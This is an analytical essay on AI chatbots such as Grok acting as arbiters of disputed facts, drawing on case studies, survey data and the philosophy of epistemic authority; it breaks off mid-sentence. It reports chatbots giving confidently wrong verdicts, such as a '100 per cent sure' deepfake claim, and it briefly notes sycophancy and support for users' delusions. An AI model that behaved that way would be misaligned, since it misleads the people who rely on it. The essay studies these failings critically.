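# AI systems as arbiters of disputed facts: authority, monopoly and independent judgement

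## What it means for an AI system to settle a factual question

People now routinely ask AI chatbots which side of a factual disagreement is right, and bystanders often treat the reply as final. The chatbots run on large language models, programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and then train further to answer questions. Some chatbots are separate apps, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others are built into services people already use. Google places AI-written summaries above its search results, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. Philosophers, computer scientists and fact-checkers disagree about whether such systems have a kind of authority, and about the consequences when a few of them answer questions for very many people.

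A typical exchange took place in June 2025, after President Trump had sent the National Guard to Los Angeles. On June 9, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photographs on X of soldiers asleep on a crowded floor. Some users suspected that the pictures were old or fake. One asked Grok where they came from, and its reply, which beSpacific's *AI Chatbots Are Making LA Protest Disinformation Worse* reprints, wrongly traced them to Afghanistan in 2021. ChatGPT made the same mistake. Another user told Newsom "You're sharing fake photos" and attached a Grok reply as proof, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, although that reply stated only that a reverse image search had not found the exact source.

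The photographs were genuine. In the PolitiFact fact-check *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, Tuquero (2025) traced them to the San Francisco Chronicle, which had published them the same day, and found no match in the military image archive that ChatGPT's answer had cited. Grok's replies changed after some hours of argument. Two days after that, Al Jazeera found a user who wrote that "@grok is full of it" but still held to its earlier answer, insisting that the pictures came from Afghanistan and that someone had "debunked" them days ago.

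### Which questions count

A disputed factual question has a true answer, at least in principle, but informed people or sizeable groups disagree about what it is. Where the photographs came from is one such question. Newsom's post also raised a value dispute, over whether Trump had treated the troops with disrespect. Two people could agree on every detail of the floor, the food and the water and still disagree about that, because they differ on what a commander owes his soldiers. Other questions are unanswered but not disputed. The Chronicle did not identify the building in the photographs and guessed that they showed the basement or loading dock of a federal building. Nobody disputed the location, so a chatbot that identified it would have provided information without settling a dispute.

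The line between factual questions and other questions is not always clear. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled 41,735 interactions with Grok on X between August and November 2025 and found users asking how far colonialism had harmed Africans. The answer depends on both records of what happened and what counts as harm. Most requests are more clearly factual. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected 47,899 requests that X users put to Grok in January and February 2026 in words such as "is this true". Almost 90% of the requests that got an answer concerned the truth of a stated claim. Most of the rest asked whether an image or video was authentic, or who had really said something.

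Here, a verdict is an AI system's answer that a disputed claim is true, false or likely to some degree. An arbiter is a person, body or system whose answer others treat as settling the dispute, so no system can become one without their cooperation. Grok rarely declines to give a verdict. Across the posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, it judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Another AI model sorted these answers, and it chose "mixed" more often than the two people who checked a sample, so the real share of "true" or "false" verdicts is probably a little higher. The same model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some people type "is this true?" to mock the poster.

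### Three ways of settling

The force of a reply depends on who sees it and what happens next. At its weakest, it is advice that one person asks for, reads and decides what to do with. Most chatbot use is like this. Grok's replies on X are public, but few people see most of them. Mei and colleagues found that half had drawn 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that opened the same conversations had a median of 39,304. A reply reaches more people when someone shares it, as with the screenshot under Newsom's post. In the same sample, users used Grok to back their own side in 19.4% of interactions and asked it to decide a contested matter, a role the researchers call "Truth Arbiter", in 11.2%.

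Correcting someone through an AI system may also draw fewer personal attacks than doing it in your own words. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 that they made through Grok. Within a day, 36 of the first group had drawn a personal attack, and none of the second had. The gap is very large, but the study was small and observational, and covered only five topics. It also counted only attacks on the person making the correction, so it would have missed insults aimed at Grok. Mei and colleagues found that users criticised Grok's behaviour in 7.9% of interactions, so some of the hostility may have shifted from the user to Grok.

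A system settles a question for more people when its operator shows one answer to everyone who looks, as search engines do with AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* describes these as short answers at the top of the page, separate from the traditional results. They appear whether or not the person searching wanted an answer from an AI. Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, also shows every reader one answer, and its articles carry the caption "fact-checked by Grok", according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

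Grokipedia also makes binding decisions on a small scale, meaning decisions that take effect whether or not anybody finds them convincing. Readers cannot edit the articles, but registered members can suggest changes, which Grok reviews. If Grok rejects a correction, the article stays as it was, even if the member still believes the correction is right. A platform that removed posts because of a model's judgement, or an insurer that refused claims for the same reason, would also be making binding decisions, with more at stake. X's correction scheme, Community Notes, leaves the equivalent decision to the ratings of human volunteers.

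### How a verdict comes about

Behind each verdict lies a series of human choices, and people made most of them long before anyone asked the question.

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In the process, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) come to store a great deal of information about the world. Later questions can draw that information out, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. Somebody has to choose the text. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates fact-checking at the European observatory, calls it the model's "diet" in DW's *How trustworthy are AI fact checks?* (2025), and warns that it already includes Russian propaganda. Musk has said openly that he wants to change what Grok is trained on. In 2025 he asked his followers to send in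 "divisive facts" for retraining the model, Al Jazeera reports.

After this stage, a model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers show it good answers to imitate, then have people compare pairs of its outputs and adjust it towards the preferred ones. In a newer method, a second model does the grading, using a written list of criteria. Developers choose who grades and what the instructions reward, and these choices can matter a lot on disputed questions. A grader who feels sure that one side is right will tend to mark down a hedged answer, while one told to reward balance will mark down a blunt answer, and either may do so without checking the fact.

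Once a question arrives, many systems run a search and give the model the results, so someone must decide which sources the search covers and how much an unvetted post should count. Grok's sources include posts by X users. In October 2025, people on X falsely accused the broadcaster MSNBC of passing off aerial footage from 2017 as new, and Grok's replies agreed with them for much of a week. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* found that the Community Note those replies cited was only a proposal and had passed no check. Senator Ted Cruz, who was among the politicians who accused the network of lying, later deleted his post.

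The operator also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. On July 6, 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt to include an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". An instruction like that makes media sources count for less in every later dispute, though it doesn't settle any particular one.

Even with all of this held constant, the verdict can vary. Models usually pick each word partly by chance, and the phrasing of the question shifts the odds. While some users were getting replies from Grok that Newsom's photographs came from Afghanistan, another user got the reply that they were real, the Daily Dot reported. One reply from Grok therefore doesn't establish how it will answer other users who ask about the same matter.

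Readers see little of the evidence behind an AI system's answer. Of the answers that Wack and Warren examined, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred only to unspecified reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

### Authority, finality, agency, monopoly

Arguments about AI arbiters tend to confuse four ideas. One is epistemic authority ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). An epistemic authority is a person or system that is better placed than you to get the truth in some domain and is recognised as such. A radiologist looking at your scan is a standard example. A source can meet one of these conditions without the other. People on X treated Grok as an authority on the troop photographs, although it was not better placed than they were to get the truth. A picture editor at the Chronicle was better placed, but hardly anyone on X thought to ask one.

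A ruling has finality if it closes a matter in practice, whether or not it is correct. The rulings of a country's highest court have finality by law, and a chatbot's answers can acquire some by accident. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu released a video of himself in a café to quell rumours that he was dead. Grok told one user that it was "100 per cent sure" the clip was a deepfake, an AI-made forgery, according to NDTV. The clip was not a deepfake. PolitiFact matched the room to earlier pictures of the café and cited a forensic firm that had found no sign of AI manipulation, while Reuters confirmed the place and date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495*. The fact-checking site BOOM judged that Grok's label had further cemented the public's doubt, though this is an observer's interpretation and not a measurement. BOOM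 also quotes an expert who says that people in such cases start from a conclusion and look for evidence to fit it, and Grok's confident verdict gave them some.

Agency means having goals and choosing actions to reach them. Whether a language model has any is contested, and the answer affects whether it makes sense to call one an authority. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate anything. They set that dispute aside and define an epistemic AI agent by what it does, as a system that pursues goals related to knowledge without sustained human input and actively shapes what people come to know. A chatbot that replies to "is this true?" plainly does something like shaping what people know, but it is harder to say that it pursues goals without sustained human input, because it waits for somebody to ask.

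An epistemic monopoly exists when one source supplies the answers and rivals cannot effectively challenge it. Popularity alone doesn't create one. If most people in a town read the same newspaper but can easily buy a second, and sometimes do, the first paper is dominant but can still be corrected. It becomes a monopoly if the second paper closes or nobody believes what it prints.

### How many people ask

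The best public figures on chatbot use are American. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, published in June 2026 and based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed in between. About a quarter use them every day. ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini at 24%, Microsoft's Copilot at 17% and Meta AI at 14%. Grok, though prominent in arguments on X, is used by 8%. The survey also found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news.

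Search summaries reach more people than any chatbot. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read them, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure, a reminder that people do not always notice where an answer came from. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* puts the share who read them at 72% among adults under 30 and 38% among those aged 65 and over.

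The number of calls on Grok on X is large and seems to be growing. Al Jazeera counted 2.3 million in one week of June 2025, and Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million in the last week of August, though a heavily viewed marketing video may have inflated that figure. By early 2026 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ found an average of 1.27 million mentions a day, rising to 1.8 million on February 28, the first day of the Iran war. Studies differ on how many of these interactions are requests for a verdict. Mei and colleagues class 21.7% as fact-checking, while *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports 7.6% for Grok and the rival bot Perplexity together.

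Most of the posts that people query display no other ruling. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 4.9% of the posts that users put to Grok ever received a Community Note, and in Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's answers outnumbered the posts that displayed a note by about thirty to one.

### From a list of links to one answer

Long before chatbots, people took disputed facts to search engines, which until recently replied with a ranked list of pages. The list showed each source separately, though the ranking was never neutral and many users stopped at the first result. If two newspapers disagreed about the soldiers on the floor, both headlines could appear on the same screen, and the reader had to choose which to open and which to believe. Media-literacy teachers have built a method on this called lateral reading, in which readers leave a doubtful page to see what other sources report.

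An AI system that composes an answer selects and combines sources for the reader. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that AI systems may collapse searching, filtering, synthesis and presentation into a single interface, which leaves fewer occasions to notice that something is off. A bad source in a list of ten is a separate entry, but in a composed paragraph its claims appear in the same tone as those from good sources. Readers of the MSNBC replies had no easy way to see how weak a source the note behind them was.

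In a good composed answer, an AI system can compare the evidence, report that it is mixed and link to the sources it used. This is a real gain for someone who would otherwise skim three headlines without weighing the evidence. Search summaries fall between a composed answer and a list of results, because readers can still scroll down to the list.

There are four competing views of AI systems as judges of disputed facts. On the first, a person who wants true beliefs should defer to the more reliable judge, whether human or machine. On the second, no single judge should be trusted, however accurate, because once everyone relies on it, nobody is in a position to catch its mistakes. On the third, a language model is not a judge because it has no beliefs or aims, and any power its verdicts have belongs to the people who build it and the people who cite it. On the fourth, there will be many rival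 judges, trained by competing companies and consulted by competing camps, so no one system's verdict will settle much.

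## The case for deferring to a more reliable system

Most people already defer to those better placed to judge, such as their doctors, and benefit from it. The case for deferring to an AI system is that people should do the same on disputed facts when the system is right about them more often than they are. Whether today's chatbots are that reliable is a separate question.

The strictest case for deference comes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* defends believing things on authority, including the teaching authority of a church. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, quotes her central condition that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". Philosophers call this preemption. Suppose you think a photograph is old because the uniforms look wrong, and then a recognised authority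 on military photographs tells you it is new. On Zagzebski's view, you stop counting the uniforms as a reason at all, rather than weighing them against the expert's judgement.

Zagzebski took the structure of her account from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law who asked when political authorities deserve obedience. Raz argued, roughly, that an authority is legitimate for you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its orders than by judging each case yourself. Zagzebski (2014) applies this to belief in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. On her view, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach a true belief by believing what they believe than by working the matter out yourself. Her other test is whether a belief you take from them is more likely to survive your later reflection than one you work out yourself.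 She sees deference as part of governing your own mind responsibly, since if you look honestly at your own record, you will sometimes find that somebody else's is better.

According to the track-record argument, you should discard your own reasons rather than give them even a little weight. Popowicz illustrates this with an authority who is 78% confident of a claim that you are inclined to reject. If you blend the two opinions, you end up below 78%, and by assumption the authority's figure was the better one. Giving your own view only a tenth of the weight brings you closer to the authority's figure but still leaves you with a worse one.

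Some philosophers accept preemption but not Zagzebski's argument for it. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), argues that she modelled authority over belief too closely on political authority, which works differently. Jäger's handbook survey, *Epistemic Authority* (2022), reports one such difference, which is that you can obey an official you do not trust, but you cannot believe an authority without trusting it as a source of truth.

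### Extending the argument to machines

The track-record argument does not require the better judge to be a person. A review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that she allows an object, or even a strategy, to take the place of a person's own attempt to get the truth.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems are epistemic authorities, as some humans are. According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald starts from how people actually defer, finds that they defer to things that hold no beliefs or give no testimony, and revises the concept of authority to include AI. Bell doubts that new definitions do much to answer the questions that matter, such as how a layperson should choose between two AI systems that disagree. He would rather treat an AI system as if it were a human witness and check where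 the comparison holds. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) makes a more modest claim, that AI can be a source of epistemic authority whether or not it is an expert. Philosophers dispute whether authority requires beliefs, but people can measure a system's track record without settling that dispute, as long as someone can score its answers.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes the machine version of preemption, which he calls AI Preemptionism, before arguing against it. On this view, a user should let the output of a recognised artificial authority replace her own reasons for or against a claim. Lange grants that this looks even more attractive than deferring to humans, because some narrow systems do not tire, lack certain human biases, and improve much faster than a specialist who needs years to build expertise. He adds that they work free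 of social and economic pressures. That claim is hard to accept for a chatbot whose owner can rewrite its standing instructions, as xAI did with Grok's in July 2025.

### A worked example

Suppose you answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and a system answers them correctly 90% of the time. Suppose also that your errors are independent, so that the system is no more likely to slip on the questions you get wrong than on the others. Over 100 questions, the average result looks like this:

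| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

The system is right on 27 of the 34 questions where you disagree, or about 79%, so in any given disagreement it is more likely than you to be right. If you always side with it, you get 90 questions right. If you instead kept your own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, with no particular skill at picking which ones, you would expect to get 85 right.

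This settles which answer to give in the system's favour, but your own opinion still matters to how confident you should be. You and the system agree on 66 questions, and the shared answer is right on 63 of them, or about 95%. When you disagree, the system is right about 79% of the time. If you discard your own opinion, as preemption demands, you will be 90% confident every time, which is too cautious when the two of you agree and too bold when you don't. Forecasters often score confidence by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. The flat 90% scores 0.090 on average, while keeping track of agreement scores 0.084. The gain is small, but it can matter when a decision depends on the answer. A newspaper might print a claim at 95% and make another phone call at 79%.

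The case for deferring also depends on how much more reliable the system is than you. Jäger remarks that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If their errors are independent, the better judge is right in only about 53% of their disagreements, so deferring gains you very little.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. In the extreme case, the system errs only on questions that you also get wrong. It is then right whenever you disagree, but when you agree, the shared answer is right only 87.5% of the time, which is worse than the system's overall record. Something like this can happen when your view and the system's answer both come from the same viral post. Your agreement supports the system's verdict only to the extent that you reached your view independently.

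### Letting your own view count

The alternative to preemption is the total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is a strong reason that you weigh together with your other reasons. In the example above, your own opinion affects how sure you should be, but never which answer you should accept. If you know something specific about the question, though, your opinion can change the answer as well.

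The 70% is an average, and on a few questions you may do far better. A soldier who had slept on that floor in Los Angeles knew that Newsom's photographs did not come from Afghanistan. When two independent opinions conflict, you can compare their odds of being right. If a system is right 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one in favour of its answer. If your evidence on this kind of question is 95% reliable, the odds are nineteen to one in favour of yours, so you will be right in 19 disagreements out of 28, or about 68%. If your evidence is exactly as reliable as the system, each answer is equally likely to be right. But people can also feel 95% sure when they are wrong, as the X user who kept insisting on Afghanistan presumably did.

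Lange turns the total evidence view into a rule. The user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself. A 90% record on chest X-rays is no evidence about yesterday's photographs.
- There are signs that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
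- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees. Two independent systems that are each right 90% of the time cancel out when they conflict, and your own 70% opinion becomes the tie-breaker.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, as the soldier would.

Since the user defers in every other case, she will usually give the same answer as a preemptionist, but she has to stay alert enough to notice when a condition applies. Lange counts this in the rule's favour, because a doctor who must look for grounds to object keeps more of her skill, and human oversight then serves to catch errors as well as to provide accountability. The rule also makes it reasonable to distrust an unproven system.

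Lange requires an AI authority to have sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to tell when it is failing. Checking these conditions takes effort, and a person who asks Grok about a video while scrolling through X is in no position to check most of them. Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify, though he thinks medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical trials come close. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has no well-defined domain, so his account supports deferring to Grok much less than deferring to an imaging system.

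### Objections and replies

Critics of preemption point out that authorities miss things. Popowicz contrasts the physicist Peter Higgs with a family doctor. A layperson's observations of everyday objects would have been useless to Higgs in thinking about quarks, but a patient's symptoms are evidence that the doctor needs and the patient has first. Lange thinks AI systems make uncritical deference more likely, because a user impressed by their success may assume the systems have already taken her reasons into account.

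A preemptionist can reply that the track record already includes these misses. The seven questions in the table that you got right and the system got wrong are part of its 10% error rate, and you have no general way to tell them from the 27 where the mistake was yours. If you have evidence that the system lacks, you can supply it and ask again, as Lange also suggests, which takes seconds with a chatbot. But this helps only if the system responds to evidence rather than insistence. When Grok's replies about the troop photographs changed after hours of argument, onlookers could not easily tell whether evidence or insistence had changed them.

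The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also worries that preemption can trap people in a corrupt community. Someone who has learned to trust a fraudulent leader sets aside the reasons that might expose the leader. Lange thinks AI systems would be even harder to escape, because they can shape what users see and don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that reveals a bad human expert. This argument fits an image classifier that gives no explanation better than it fits a chatbot. A chatbot can hedge and offer reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced its answer.

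Preemptionists answer that you can defer on a question while still judging who deserves deference. Jäger recalls Zagzebski's problem of the outrageous belief, in which a doctor whose advice has always been sound suddenly tells you to take 4,000 pills a day. You don't need medical training to reject that advice. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, Jäger reports, thinks laypeople can always fall back on reasons from outside the field. Other authorities may disagree, the expert may have made a logical mistake, or the claim may have false implications elsewhere. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* similarly defends a narrower preemption thesis that permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

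These replies work well against outrageous claims, but less well against a system that errs slightly in the same direction for years, because no single verdict would look as outrageous as the 4,000 pills. Checking one authority against others is also possible only while other authorities exist.

The last objection is that deference can leave you without reasons of your own for what you believe. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger called preemption a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to submit their judgement to a sovereign. If you believe something purely on an authority's word, your own reasons no longer support that belief, and if the authority gives no reasons, you have none to replace them. Lange describes a doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most. She may well be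 right, but she does not understand why. Popowicz adds that the demand to set aside your own reasons is psychologically implausible, because people cannot keep a reason in mind without being influenced by it.

Zagzebski thinks that if you have to choose between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all your reasons, you should prefer having more true beliefs. This seems right for a question such as when somebody took a photograph, where there is little to understand beyond the answer. It is less convincing for a question such as whether a vaccine causes an illness, because someone who understands why it doesn't can judge the next rumour without help.

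### A shared set of facts

Deference might also be good for a society if many people defer to systems that give roughly the same answers as each other and as experts. Part of the appeal is that most people cannot call an epidemiologist, but they can ask a chatbot follow-up questions at any hour for little or no money. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) considers whether language models could outperform human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies, and sees promise in making expertise more accessible, but also difficulties.

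The philosopher Dan Williams made the broader argument in March 2026, in an essay on his blog Conspicuous Cognition. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his thesis that social media moved power from experts to the masses, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Williams calls the models a "technocratising force". According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, he compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, which would assemble the facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and policymakers. Williams says Silicon Valley companies are now carrying out that idea through commercial chatbots.

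Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, expresses the same idea as a distinction between media that divide a population's picture of reality, such as the printing press and social media, and media that unite it, such as network television. His main example for AI is the killing of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok whether video of the shooting showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that it did not, which displeased many of Musk's conservative followers, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers. He attributes the similarity to training on much the same text. He also argues that a model behaves in basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context, whereas a social media feed adapts to each person.

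Other writers reached similar conclusions. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes an author who had expected AI to break up shared reality and came to suspect that a handful of systems was restoring it. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times made a related case in a column of March 28, using data from a large American election survey. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reprints the column's opening, but pairs it with an article on "AI psychosis". Matthews, who calls his own theory provisional, has a similar doubt. Chatbots can be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, and in the worst cases they have supported delusions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, depending on their instructions.

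If the convergence is real, people could spend less time disputing facts and more time arguing about how to judge them. Had both sides immediately accepted that Newsom's photographs were genuine, they could have spent those days arguing about whether Trump had treated the troops with disrespect. Television once gave Americans a shared picture of events. Matthews cites a history of TV news according to which, in the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three network newscasts. He acknowledges that the picture the networks agreed on was limited and slanted. In 1961, for example, the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging segregation on interstate buses.

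## The case against a single arbiter, even an accurate one

Viewers could hardly detect what television news left out, because the three networks largely omitted the same things. A far more accurate source could also have flaws that its users can hardly detect. Suppose an AI system answers 90% of disputed questions correctly. People can know that figure only by checking the system's answers against answers they reached some other way. If everyone then relies on the system and stops using other methods, its accuracy could fall to 70% without anyone noticing.

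The case against a single arbiter draws on a Victorian defence of free speech, an economic theory of bad advice, and a recent mathematical model of AI systems that learn from the people they inform. None of the three depends on the arbiter usually being wrong.

### Mill on silencing dissent

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who forbids an opinion because it is false assumes that they are infallible. By assuming infallibility, he meant deciding a question for other people "without allowing them to hear what can be said on the contrary side", not merely being certain of the answer.

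Mill himself raised an obvious objection. Governments acting on fallible judgement levy bad taxes and fight unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. By the same reasoning, they should be able to ban an opinion that they have good reason to think false and harmful. Mill replied that we are entitled to act on a belief only because others have been free to attack it and have failed, so a ban removes the grounds for our confidence. He thought even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody could question it, and half a century later Einstein showed that it needed correcting.

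His second argument applies even when the official opinion is true. People who never hear it challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They cannot answer the simplest objection, and they may drop the belief when they meet one. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. On other subjects, he thought, another explanation of the same facts is always possible, and you don't understand your opinion until you know why the other explanation fails. The photographs of sleeping soldiers could have been new, old or forged. Someone who knows only that an arbiter called them genuine can't explain why they aren't old or forged.

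How far this argument applies to AI systems depends on how their verdicts are used. Mill was writing about suppression, and a chatbot doesn't suppress anything by answering a question, however many people ask it. Newsom's critics could keep posting after Grok changed its answer, and some did. But Mill also applied his argument to social stigma, which he thought silenced more people in England than the courts did. A public verdict under someone's post might add to that pressure, though this is conjecture.

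His first argument applies fully to a platform that deletes posts because a model has judged them false. It applies less to Grokipedia, where a member whose correction Grok rejects can publish it somewhere else, and less again to a search summary with the ordinary results underneath. The argument about dead dogma is harder to escape because it applies even when nobody suppresses anything. A reader can hold a true belief as dogma because the answer came without the objections. A chatbot will give the objections if asked, which is more than most newspapers offer, but how much this helps depends on how many people ask.

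### Koppl on monopoly and bad advice

Mill gives reasons for keeping challenges possible, but he says less about why a sole judge would start giving worse answers. Roger Koppl, an economist at Syracuse University, offers an explanation in *Expert Failure* (2018). He defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion, treats expert opinion as something people buy and sell, and argues that monopoly harms it much as it harms other goods.

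In *Public health and expert failure*, Koppl (2021) assumes that experts are ordinary people with limited knowledge and mixed motives, and that incentives skew even their honest mistakes. He gives the example of an econometrician who searches harder for errors when she gets a result she didn't want than when she gets the one she hoped for. Her published work therefore leans in one direction, although she never cheats. A rival who hoped for the opposite result would look for the errors she missed.

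He sorts arrangements for expert advice by whether the expert has rivals and whether the expert makes the decision or only advises:

| | One expert | Competing experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides | State eugenics programmes, central economic planning. Highest risk of failure | School vouchers, representative democracy |
| Non-expert decides | Religion in a theocratic state | Consumer Reports, venture capital. Lowest risk of failure |

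Someone who asks Grok about a photograph and then looks elsewhere is in the bottom-right cell. A platform that deleted posts on one model's judgement would be in the top left. The table omits the expert's present accuracy because Koppl is predicting how the arrangement will affect the advice.

The rivalry Koppl has in mind requires several advisers with independent opinions. Advisers who share their errors will agree with each other, and whoever takes the advice may mistake this for a scientific consensus. He would even prevent advisory teams from collaborating. He also thinks two opinions are too few. In an experiment he and two colleagues published in 2008, extra opinions improved the results only when there were at least three, and more than three brought no further gain. The advisers should come from several disciplines, since a panel of epidemiologists may all overlook the same economic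 cost. New advisers must also be free to enter.

Someone also has to argue against the emerging conclusion, and Koppl recommends giving that job to "red teams". Mill praised an older version, the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. But Koppl agrees with a reviewer of his paper that a red team is a weaker safeguard than people who actually disagree. A chatbot that argues against its own verdict on request is presumably a weaker safeguard too.

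Koppl's main example is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the British government in a crisis. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, SAGE reviewed work from three independent groups of modellers. By May 2020 the government was describing SAGE's role as providing "unified scientific advice". Koppl blames SAGE for at least one clear failure, giving too little weight to the economic costs of lockdowns, and attributes this partly to the lack of economists among its core members. He concedes that most other examples from the pandemic are contested. A single case also can't show that three competing teams would have done better.

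Competition can also fail when an adviser has competitors but only one client for a particular opinion. In the Duke University rape case, the district attorney Michael Nifong induced a private DNA laboratory to withhold evidence that favoured the accused. The laboratory could have found other customers, but only Nifong was paying for that opinion. A chatbot answering a single user is in a similar position, since the company behind it has some reason to keep her happy. Koppl's remedy is for the client to consult several advisers. Each expects the others to be heard and so has to explain why their own answer is better. This tends to make experts "less like mysterious wizards and more like helpful teachers".

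In *Cascading expert failure*, Murphy (2022) uses a network model to show how a small expert failure can spread through several sectors, including some that never bought the advice. An arbiter's wrong verdict could spread the same way if it went unchecked and reporters, teachers and other software all relied on it.

Koppl's theory is about people, but it probably also applies to language models, with the company that builds the model in the expert's place. A model has no salary or reputation to protect, but the company has income and a reputation, and its choices about training and instructions can favor its own interests, as the econometrician's choices did.

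Experiments on selling advice give a better reason to doubt that competition will help. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), advisers tried to sell their judgements to customers. They expressed too much confidence, which helped them sell, and competition between them increased this overconfidence. Rival chatbots might therefore expose each other's errors while all sounding as certain as Grok did when it stated that it was "100 per cent sure" the Netanyahu video was a deepfake.

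### Five weaker judges against one better one

Simple arithmetic shows how much independence is worth. Take one arbiter that is right 90% of the time, and five systems that are each right 80% of the time. If the five make their mistakes independently, and you accept whichever answer at least three of them give, you will be right about 94% of the time. The five weaker systems together beat the better one. With only three, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, just short of the single arbiter. (Koppl's experiment found no gain beyond three, perhaps because its participants did not err independently.)

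The way the five split also indicates how far to trust the result:

| Split among the five | How often it happens | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 42% | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 26% | 80% |

When five arbiters split three to two, their disagreement is a warning to look further. A single arbiter can say how confident it is in its answer, but you have to trust it about that too.

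The panel's advantage depends on the five systems erring independently. If they always err together, perhaps because they learned from the same text, their majority is right only 80% of the time, well below the single arbiter's 90%. They also agree on every question, so a unanimous verdict, which would almost certainly be right if their errors were independent, is wrong one time in five. The advantage disappears well before that extreme. Suppose that on some questions all five repeat one source, which is right 80% of the time, and that on the rest they err independently. Once the shared source supplies the answer to about 30% of the questions, the panel is no more accurate than the single arbiter. Much of the case for relying on several models therefore depends on how often real models make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured.

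The most accurate system can also be part of a panel, though. If the 90% system votes alongside two independent 80% systems, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. Adding less accurate systems can therefore improve on even the best system's accuracy, provided that they make different mistakes.

### An aggregator that learns from its own audience

The systems in that calculation have fixed abilities, and their answers don't affect the answers they give later. Real systems train on text that people write, and more and more of those people have already read an AI system's answer. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop mathematically, using an aggregator that pools many people's beliefs into one answer and gives that answer back to them.

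The model starts from an older one by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly revise their beliefs by averaging those of the people they listen to. Each person *i* begins with one piece of evidence about some number, such as the size of a crowd, and takes it as their first belief, *p*ᵢ(0). The evidence is noisy but not biased in either direction. In the first round, people average what they hear from each other, and the aggregator takes its first reading of their initial beliefs. After that, three rules apply in every round:

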